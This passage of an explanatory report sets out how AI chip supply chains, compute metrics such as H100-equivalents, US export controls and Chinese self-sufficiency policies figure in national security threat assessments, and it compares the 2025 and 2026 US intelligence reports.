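# AI chips and computing power in national security assessments

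## What is a compute supply chain, and why do threat assessments consider it?

Compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A compute supply chain is the series of firms and factories that turns a chip design into a working machine supplied with power. Governments study this chain to judge how capable a rival's AI may become. They also study it because few governments could replace a foreign supplier that stopped delivering.

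Writers differ on what the supply chain includes. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) includes data, models and software as well as hardware. She warns that a definition can be too broad to be useful for setting priorities, or so narrow that it leaves out a risk. Security work on compute mostly covers the hardware, which can be counted.

### From a design to a running chip

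The Nvidia H200 is a convenient example because data centres use it widely and the US and Chinese governments have argued over it for years. Its supply chain has several chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that losing one would stop production.

Nvidia, a California company, designs the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers arrange about 80 billion transistors using software from a few vendors, chiefly Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and the German-owned Siemens EDA. The finished design is a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip.

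Lithography machines then project those patterns with light onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines in one exposure. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. The Dutch government, under American pressure, does not let ASML ship them to China. A Chinese factory can still print fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but the extra steps take time and tend to lower the yield, the share of chips that work.

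Foundries are companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200. A wafer spends roughly three months in the plant, going through hundreds of rounds of printing, etching and coating on machines that come mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also run advanced plants, but TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips. China's largest foundry is SMIC.

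A finished processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of the world's HBM. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that mounts the processor and its memory stacks together on a densely wired silicon base. Packaging gets less attention than fabrication, but a country that builds a foundry may still have to send its chips abroad to be packaged. Brackett calls packaging a bottleneck for American production and wants federal subsidies aimed at it.

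Server makers, many of them Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, put eight H200s on a board and add ordinary processors, network links and cooling. At full load such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the chips need around 125 megawatts, not including cooling for the building. A shortage of electricity can therefore limit compute as much as a shortage of chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a May 2025 agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates for both a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

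H200 chips bound for China first travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% tariff and an independent laboratory tests a sample. Chips that complete this process may still go unused. Around 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong in November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An analyst who counted those chips as Chinese compute on the day of sale would have greatly overestimated how much computing power they had added.

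### The H100-equivalent

Countries own different mixtures of chips, so a plain count is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts instead convert each type into the number of Nvidia H100s (the H200's predecessor) that would have the same computing performance. One common method uses total processing performance (TPP), the measure in American export rules. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely by using shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of roughly 15,800.

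Take the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. It performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

- 1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900 TPP
- 20,900 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1.32 H100-equivalents

A data centre with 10,000 MI325Xs thus holds about 13,200 H100-equivalents.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents leaves out memory, networking and software. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so it counts as exactly 1.0, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and moves data to the processor over 40% faster. When a large model answers users, the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory, and Nvidia has advertised nearly double the H100's speed on one such task. Slow links between chips also reduce performance, and ten thousand chips connected this way cannot train one large model efficiently. Nvidia has refined its programming tools for many years, so an engineer who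 moves to a Chinese chip of the same nominal speed may get less work out of it. Even on Nvidia hardware, large training runs often achieve less than half of the theoretical peak speed.

American regulators also look beyond processing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, requires firms that want to sell H200-class chips to China to report the chips' memory bandwidth, memory capacity, chip-to-chip bandwidth and peak power as well (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). H100-equivalents are good for roughly comparing the size of two stockpiles, but they are a poor guide when the gap is small or when one side's chips have weak memory or networking.

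### Threat assessments and the words in them

A threat assessment is an official judgment of what adversaries can do and what they intend. U.S. intelligence agencies publish one each year. A net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of both sides, and a supply-chain risk review examines what the country itself would lose if a supplier failed.

Suppose a threat assessment, a net assessment and a risk review all deal with TSMC's plants in Taiwan. The threat assessment would cover whether China could blockade the island and whether its leaders intend to. The net assessment would compare how much a blockade would harm American and Chinese AI, given that Chinese firms also want TSMC's chips and that China has foundries of its own. The risk review would estimate how many months American data centres could go without new deliveries, and identify who else could make the parts. The same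 production figures might appear in all three documents and support quite different conclusions. For example, a threat assessment that reports fast growth in Chinese chip production need not mention that American production grew faster.

Intelligence analysts state likelihood in a fixed vocabulary, known as estimative language. The need for one became plain in 1951, when a US estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, now ties the words to bands:

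| Terms | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

If an agency writes that China will "probably" reach some level of chip production, it is also saying there is a 20% to 45% chance that China will not. Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning are. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. It binds only American intelligence agencies, so "likely" has no agreed numerical meaning when a think tank or a minister uses it.

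### What analysts use compute for

One reason threat assessments consider the compute supply chain is to estimate a rival's computing capacity. Analysts add up the chips that a country makes, buys, smuggles and rents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. On that forecast, counting only Chinese production and licensed imports would miss almost two-fifths of the total.

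Governments also study the compute supply chain to find their own weak points. The most obvious one for the United States is its dependence on Taiwan, but it also depends on other countries further up the chain, for raw materials. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to late January 2027.

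The third use, judging when a capability may arrive, is the most speculative. It rests on two trends. The most advanced models need more compute each year, while the compute needed to match a given model falls. Egan estimates that this amount halves every eight months. Suppose a leading firm trains a model today and its rival has one-eighth of the chips. Three halvings close that gap, so the rival could match today's model in 24 months without any new chips. If it also doubled its stock every year, it would take a little over 14 months, though the leader would have a more advanced model by then.

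Such a calculation can easily underestimate the pace of progress. Egan notes that the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Many people in the industry believe DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's work, perhaps through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. No chip count would have predicted such a short gap. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, often start from similar arithmetic, with the added difficulty that nobody knows how much compute AGI would take.

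### Why hardware appeals to analysts

Chips are physical objects, while people can share algorithms in papers and conversations and copy a trained model onto a few disks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on earlier work, gives three reasons why governments seek to control chips. Large training runs need sites that use a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. A state can deny chips to a buyer. Computing operations can be counted, which makes them a rough proxy for capability.

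The small number of manufacturers also makes chips easier to track. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one country might check another's compliance with an AI treaty, and prefers tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at splitting one training run across many small sites, but the chips all come from a few plants. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence agency without a treaty or a right of inspection, although it has less access.

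Chip factories are also slow to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, even with ample money and a friendly government. A country that wants far more advanced chips in three years must therefore already be building factories and ordering machines, and analysts can detect both using satellite images and customs data. This gives them more warning than most other parts of AI do.

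Ansari identifies several limits to this approach. Analysts cannot use a power meter to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and he found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. Export controls depend on someone being able to check where chips go after sale, but they do not provide a way to do so. I would therefore rely on a hardware count only as far as the chips have been reliably tracked. Ansari also expects chipmaking to become less concentrated over time.

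### Export controls since 2022

Miller writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that American officials had concluded by 2022 that hosting the leading AI companies and the most data centres would strengthen the United States against China. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. It tightened the restrictions a year later with two new rules, one of which, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking machines. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to delay China's development of advanced AI, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued further checks for foundries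 and packaging firms, along with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. BIS loosened its controls on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial for H200-class chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. Sellers must show, among other things, that American customers will face no delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

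That licensing policy still stood in late November 2026, when the H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access, which means renting chips in another country through a cloud service. Its main test, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,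 with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

US approval to sell AI chips to China has not led to steady sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its third quarter, but on 17 November its interim chief executive told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

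## What do US threat assessments say about AI hardware?

American officials who decide on licences for chips like the H200 can read classified intelligence about China's own chip production. The public gets much less information, mainly from the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes on behalf of the country's 18 intelligence organisations. The 2025 edition had a short but fairly specific paragraph on Chinese chipmaking. The 2026 edition gives AI more space but contains no figures on chips.

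Congress requires the report under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. In both editions, ODNI says it focuses on the most direct and serious threats, primarily during the next year. A year is a short time in chipmaking, so a Chinese chip factory that breaks ground this spring would make no difference within that period.

### Chinese chipmaking in the 2025 edition

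ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) says that China had made progress in producing 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining. The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. TSMC reached 7 nanometres in 2018 and makes the H200 on a process about one generation newer. Chinese factories reached 7 nanometres with DUV lithography machines they already owned. The agencies judged that China would have trouble making such chips at high quality and in high volume without EUV machines. They also said Chinese researchers were looking for ways to reach 3 nanometres with DUV.

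This is the most useful sentence on advanced chips in either edition, but it's hard to do much with because it has no likelihood term or quantity. The judgment would hold if SMIC made 200,000 good AI chips a year, or if it made a million after struggling with quality. An unclassified number was possible, since Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year.

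The agencies also mentioned only phones and cryptocurrency mining, although SMIC was by then making Ascend processors on its 7-nanometre process too. AI processors are much larger than phone chips, so each one is more likely to contain a flaw. A factory can therefore supply chips for a successful phone and still lose most of its AI chips to flaws. If flaws fell at random on a wafer, averaging one for every five square centimetres, about 82% of phone chips measuring one square centimetre would have no flaws, compared with about 30% of AI chips measuring six square centimetres.

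The paragraph's one precise figure is ODNI's statement that China had 39.3% of the world's capacity for "legacy" logic chips, which do calculations and are made with processes of 28 nanometres or older. These chips go into cars, appliances, factory equipment and many military and medical systems. Nobody trains a leading AI model on them, so the figure is relevant to American dependence on Chinese factories but has very little bearing on Chinese AI.

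ODNI gave no source for the 39.3%. In her Senate testimony that month, also titled *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Gabbard 2025), the then director of national intelligence said the agencies draw on private-sector information as well as their own collection. The figure probably comes from an industry database, because it is a capacity share given to one decimal place.

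The agencies also expected China to add more legacy capacity through 2028 than the rest of the world combined. That could mean a small change or a large one. Call the world's current capacity 100 units, of which China has 39.3:

- If the world adds 20 units and China builds just over half of them, its share rises to about 41%.
- If the world adds 40 units and China builds three-quarters of them, its share rises to about 49.5%.

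Both outcomes fit the forecast, though a carmaker worried about its suppliers would care a good deal which one it was.

The agencies gave a clearer description of Russia than of China. They wrote that Russia's few chipmakers had mastered only 65-nanometre production and hoped to mass-produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. TSMC was already mass-producing 28-nanometre chips in 2011, which puts Russia about two decades behind. Readers can also check in 2030 whether Russia met its target.

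### What changed in 2026

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gives AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions did, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted. AI has its own section, next to quantum computing and ahead of the sections on military, space and cyber threats. One paragraph of that section covers hardware. The agencies wrote that advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI research because they let developers train the largest models at speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible. Few regions can design and make such chips, so the United States, China and other countries all want to produce them at home.

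The 2026 paragraph is accurate, and it connects AI and chips, which the agencies had covered in separate paragraphs in 2025. But it would apply to almost any country with an AI industry, and it includes no judgment of how many advanced chips China makes or how good they are.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's advanced chips | 7 nanometres with DUV; high volume difficult without EUV | No judgment of output |
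| China's older logic chips | 39.3% of world capacity | No figure |
| Why AI needs advanced chips | No explanation | They make the largest training runs possible |
| China's aim in AI by 2030 | Become the most influential AI power | Become the global AI leader |
| Effect of a Taiwan conflict on US access to semiconductors | "would disrupt" | "may disrupt" |
| Russia's chips | 65 nanometres; target of 28 by 2030 | No judgment |

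In the 2026 assessment, the agencies came closest to a judgment on Chinese chips in the chapter on Asia. They wrote that China will likely keep the United States dependent on it for critical minerals and other goods while speeding up its efforts to depend less on America for semiconductors and AI. They did not say how far those efforts have progressed.

A change of layout may partly explain the loss of the chip paragraph. ODNI arranged the 2025 edition mostly by country, and the paragraph was in a technology section of the China chapter. In remarks carried by Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment*, Gabbard explained that the 2026 edition follows the order of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland and then moving to global risks. The reorganization removed the China technology section. But the new edition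 still has a full-page overview of China, which could have included a sentence about 7-nanometre production.

Politics may also explain why ODNI dropped the figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security had loosened its policy on H200 sales to China two months earlier, and people on both sides of that decision would have used any official judgment of what Chinese factories could make to argue their case. ODNI gives no reason in its introduction or foreword, so this is a guess.

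### China's 2030 goal

The 2025 and 2026 assessments both give 2030 as the year by which China wants to overtake the United States in AI. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for this, a term they use for a probability of 95% to 99%. In 2026 they stated the aim as a fact.

The probability in the 2025 edition applies only to whether China has a strategy to lead in AI by 2030, a goal its government published in 2017. Neither edition gives odds that China will succeed, which is harder to judge and depends on hardware.

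The 2026 edition lists what China is using to spread AI at home and abroad: a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and foreign partnerships. Chips aren't on the list. The agencies may have left them out because they regard chips as China's weak point, or because the sentence is about adoption, which takes less computing power than developing the most advanced models.

### Taiwan: "would disrupt" and "may disrupt"

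In 2025 ODNI wrote that a conflict between China and Taiwan "would disrupt" American access to trade and semiconductor technology. A year later ODNI changed "would disrupt" to "may disrupt" and left the rest of the sentence almost unchanged.

"May" looks like a softer judgment than "would", which leaves little doubt about what follows if a conflict breaks out. "May" covers nearly any probability, and it isn't one of the terms that Intelligence Community Directive 203 ties to a percentage. Given TSMC's position, it is hard to imagine a war over Taiwan that didn't disrupt American chip supplies.

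But the agencies made other parts of the same paragraph firmer. In 2025 they wrote that there would "likely" be significant and costly consequences even if the United States stayed out. In 2026 they dropped "likely" and added that the conflict would disrupt technology supply chains and frighten investors. So in the 2026 paragraph they wrote that disruption "may" happen and, two sentences later, that it "would". This looks more like uneven drafting than a considered decision that Taiwan's chips matter less. "May" would also suit a limited conflict better than "would", since seizing a small outlying island, for example, might leave most shipments untouched.

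The 2026 edition is more explicit than its predecessor about whether a conflict over Taiwan will happen. The agencies assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. They also reported that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. This is somewhat reassuring for American chip buyers, but a blockade could stop deliveries without a landing. Neither edition estimates how long a disruption would last or how many chips would be lost. Models of a Taiwan crisis try to estimate both.

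### What both editions leave out

Neither edition contains the phrase "general intelligence" or the word "compute". The agencies therefore gave no public view on when AGI might arrive or how much hardware it would need, even though Congress had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to set up a committee on advanced AI that would consider AGI.

The phrase "export controls" appears four times in the 2025 assessment. Three of those mentions concern Russia or the partners that help it withstand the controls. The fourth mentions chip controls only as the reason for China's 2024 ban on exports of gallium and other metals. The phrase appears twice in the 2026 assessment, both times about Russia. So the main public intelligence report did not assess in either year whether American chip controls were working, while the government tightened some and relaxed others.

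Both editions also leave out rented chips and the smuggling of AI chips. In 2025 the agencies listed sanctions evasion among the ways China acquires technology, but they did not apply it to AI hardware. Chinese firms rent compute abroad and smuggle in chips, so even a detailed paragraph on SMIC's factories would not have covered all the computing power they use.

The one-year horizon can't fully explain these omissions, because the agencies look much further ahead on other subjects. In 2026 they projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, even though foreign governments work hard to hide these weapons. American agencies have been counting missiles since the 1950s, so they have had much longer to agree on methods and on what they can safely publish than they have had with AI chips. Still, the missile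 forecast shows that the agencies can include a long-range estimate of a rival's production in this report when they want to.

### The Defense Intelligence Agency on export controls

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, gives Congress its own threat assessment. In the *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*, submitted to a House Armed Services subcommittee, then-director Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse (2025) called microelectronics the "linchpin of technology competition" and a critical chokepoint. He used "chokepoint" more loosely than supply-chain analysts do, to mean that a country without high-end chips will struggle to develop AI, quantum computers and other technologies that need a lot of computing.

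Kruse also wrote that export controls limit China's access to American and allied technology and are slowing its efforts, a judgment missing from the two Annual Threat Assessments. In response, China has worked to close the gap by using less efficient techniques with older equipment and by exploiting policy loopholes. The techniques he meant probably include repeated exposures with DUV machines.

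Supporters of export controls can quote this passage as an official statement that the controls slow China down, and critics can quote it as an official statement that China is finding ways around them. Kruse's statement doesn't estimate the size of the effect, however. To say that the controls had set China back two years, for example, DIA would have to estimate where Chinese chipmaking would stand today without them, allowing for the money that China has put into its own suppliers because of the controls. The statement therefore supports the claim that the controls have had some effect, but it doesn't show whether they were worthwhile.

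Kruse also said that American and allied screening had limited China's ability to invest directly in chip companies that could help its military, so China had turned to indirect investments that hide its involvement. Analysts who rely on a list of openly Chinese-owned firms will therefore miss some relevant companies. Kruse placed Russia well behind the leaders and said it was buying chips for its military through private companies in China and elsewhere, by slower and more expensive routes.

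DIA submitted another statement in 2026, under Lieutenant General James Adams. Adams wrote that China wants to be technologically self-sufficient by 2049 and to dominate a range of technologies, including AI and advanced semiconductors. He tied these goals to a Chinese effort to move technology and resources more freely between civilian companies and the armed forces. That effort is one reason American officials worry about chips sold to ordinary Chinese firms.

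If China aims to lead in AI by 2030, as the Annual Threat Assessments state, but allows itself until 2049 to do without foreign technology, its leaders may expect to rely on some foreign equipment or chips during the years that matter most for the first goal. However, self-sufficiency covers far more than chips, and China could achieve it in any one industry before 2049.

### What the White House asked agencies to find out

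Public assessments show only what agencies chose to publish. Two White House documents show more of what presidents wanted them to work on.

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Three of its tasks bear on hardware:

- The National Security Council staff and ODNI had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities. They were to recommend changes that would help agencies spot foreign intelligence threats to American AI and to related industries such as chip design and production.
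- ODNI, working with several departments, had 180 days to identify the critical nodes in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways in which foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. It was then to keep this work up to date.
- The director of the National Economic Council had 180 days to coordinate an assessment of the competitive advantage of America's private AI sector and the risks to it. The suggested topics included chip design, manufacturing and packaging, along with computing resources and the electricity they need.

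The second task is a supply-chain risk review. A foreign government that wanted to slow American AI might attack a packaging plant or bribe an engineer at a firm that makes lithography parts, and ODNI was to identify the most realistic of such routes. The economic assessment comes closer to a net assessment, because judging a competitive advantage requires looking at the competitors. None of the three tasks required a count of China's AI chips, although a good economic assessment would have needed one.

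The deadlines fell on 22 January and 22 April 2025, after Biden had left office on 20 January. On the day Biden left, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the memorandum. He also told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. Neither his order that day nor the AI order he signed three days later revoked the AI memorandum by name. Its standing depends on the outcome of the review, which the White House does not appear to have published. Outsiders can't assume that agencies finished the three tasks or that they dropped them.

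The government also does not appear to have released the list of critical nodes or the economic assessment. Keeping the list secret makes sense because an attacker could use it to choose targets, but secrecy is harder to justify for an economic assessment of private companies. A few days before Biden left office, the Council of Economic Advisers did publish a study of the AI talent market that the same memorandum had requested.

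The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists recommended actions, so its effect depends on whether agencies carry them out. It recommends that intelligence agencies collect and share information on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It also calls for regular net assessments comparing how far American, competing and hostile national security establishments have adopted AI. These would not necessarily show how many advanced chips a military has, because it could use AI widely while renting computing power or running small models on modest chips.

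The plan's hardware recommendations deal mainly with where American chips end up. It recommends that the Commerce Department work with intelligence officials to enforce export controls worldwide and watch for countries through which chips may be leaking. It also suggests exploring features that would make it possible to verify a chip's location after sale. If these measures worked, they would help analysts count foreign-made chips in China, but analysts would learn little from them about what SMIC produces.

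Some work under the plan has become public. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of the performance and security of DeepSeek's models. An evaluator can test both by downloading the models, but estimating the hardware DeepSeek used requires information that the company and its suppliers have strong reasons to keep private.

### Is the public version too thin?

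The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the assessment leaves policymakers ill-prepared by understating cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan. The article still considers the assessment sharper than the intelligence analysis in the administration's strategy documents.

An allied government deciding whether to join a new American restriction on chipmaking equipment would want to know how many AI chips China can make now, how many it could make in three years, and how much the restriction would reduce that number. The 2025 edition of the US threat assessment states only which generation of chips China had reached and that volume production would be difficult, and the 2026 edition states only that chips are important.

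Agencies say the missing detail belongs in classified versions. In both editions, ODNI offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, and Kruse and Adams each noted that further details exist at higher classifications. Agencies have good reasons to withhold this information. If an agency published the exact yield at a Chinese plant, the plant's managers could work out who had access to that number and find the source. Publishing what it knew about a smuggling route would give the smugglers time to change it.

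That answer works for officials with the right clearances but does little for companies that build data centres, many allied officials, or voters who want to judge whether a president was right to allow H200 sales. It also doesn't explain the change between the two editions. The 39.3% figure and the judgment on 7-nanometre chips were safe to print in March 2025, and updated versions would probably have been safe in March 2026.

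A classified estimate can still be wrong. When a figure is public, outside specialists can check it against company accounts, trade data and chips they have taken apart, and can point out errors before a government relies on it. ODNI could get some of that benefit without exposing its sources by publishing a broad range for China's annual output of AI chips, with a confidence level.

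## How do China, Europe and other governments assess the same supply chain?

China does not publish a counterpart to the American Annual Threat Assessment, so outsiders learn how its leaders see the compute supply chain from plans, speeches and press reports based on unnamed officials. American agencies worry about how much advanced hardware China can get, and Chinese leaders worry that the US government has so much influence over that supply.

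### The self-sufficiency targets put to Xi Jinping

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met the heads of leading Chinese technology companies, including Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips. Ren told Xi that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the whole semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

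Ren's 70% figure was a businessman's promise to his president, and it's unclear what the figure measures. Suppose an AI chip needs ten inputs of equal value and Chinese firms make seven of them. China would be 70% self-sufficient by value, but it couldn't finish a single chip if foreign suppliers withheld the other three. If Ren meant that 70% of the chips China uses would be made entirely in China, the country would be far less exposed.

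Accounts of Ren's mood also differ. According to The Vibes' *China's concerns about lack of chips have eased, says Huawei founder* (2025), the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported him as saying that worries about a "lack of core and soul", meaning homegrown chips and operating systems, had eased. Trivium China's *Huawei founder says China tech sector in danger* (2025) describes an apparent leak of his speech, still unverified, that was much gloomier. In it, Ren called the next five years a "window of life and death" for Chinese technology and described its successes as superficial. The People's Daily published its summary three days after the leak. Its editors may have picked out the reassuring parts of the speech, or they may have been correcting a fake leak.

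That summer Huawei gave a more cautious forecast to Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who chairs the party's science and technology commission. It told him that China could become partly self-sufficient in key AI components within three years. Ding then set up a committee modelled on the teams that built China's nuclear weapons in the 1960s, with a group of specialists for each part of the chain, including chip design, high-bandwidth memory and manufacturing. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report, as retold by the Polish technology site Spider's Web in *"Kto nie używa krajowych chipów, jest zdrajcą". Pekin odpala tryb atomowy* (2026).

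China has reduced its reliance on foreign AI chips, at least by market share. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited the research firm IDC in telling a House committee that Chinese-made chips took 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90%. But market share is a poor measure of strength when imports are restricted. If Chinese firms bought a million chips, 400,000 of them domestic, the domestic share would be 40%. If imports then fell by 300,000 and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 57% even though the firms were buying fewer chips overall.

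### Security objections to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did.

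The worry was still reasonable, because eight days earlier the AI Action Plan had suggested exploring location checks for chips. If chips reported their location, American officials could learn something about Chinese data centres as well as about smuggling.

Chinese officials seem to have had other motives too. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep the country dependent on American technology. Ding and other senior officials took this as an insult, according to the Wall Street Journal report, which udn's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* also retells. Regulators then privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while publicly raising doubts about the chips' security.

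Beijing's handling of the H200 in January 2026 helps to separate these motives. Early that month Bloomberg reported that China would let companies buy the chip for commercial use but bar the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure on security grounds, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). One would expect a government that feared backdoors to bar sensitive users. Within days, however, officials had reportedly told some technology companies that they would approve purchases only in special cases, such as university research. Fear of backdoors doesn't explain very well why a shopping company should go without chips that a university may have, and a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains it better.

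### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

Beijing had asked some companies that same month to halt their H200 orders and was considering making them buy domestic AI chips, according to Reuters' *China Tells Tech Firms to Halt Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, an American technology publication. One idea was to require H200 buyers to also buy a set percentage of Chinese chips. Officials then told companies to buy H200s only when "necessary" without defining the word, which let them relax the policy later without announcing a change.

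Liu (2026) reported in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, an article for the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, that by July market sources were describing direct pressure from Beijing to use more local chips. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that Ding had warned China's largest AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. Many outlets repeated the remark, but they all seem to rely on the Journal's unnamed sources.

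The government also uses financial incentives to favour Chinese chips. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments published at Stanford University, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to discount domestic products by 20% when agencies compare bids. A Chinese bid of 120 million yuan would then count as 96 million and beat a foreign bid of 100 million. Some data centres that use Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Sun argues that such incentives lead companies to align with the state before it formally requires them to.

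American policy now pushes in the same direction. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips because of the November rule on remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting them.

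People in China disagree about how much American chip controls hurt the country's AI industry. In November 2026 the state-run Global Times argued in *Hyping supremacy of US chips is too narcissistic* that further controls had a rapidly diminishing effect on Chinese AI. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the switch away from Nvidia "sets everyone back in China". Lau has a commercial interest in keeping access to Nvidia, but his company has to make the switch work, and the Global Times offered no figures. Some evidence also supports Lau. The Chinese AI company Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot AI has warned that without overseas compute the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to over a year.

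### Computing power in the 15th Five-Year Plan

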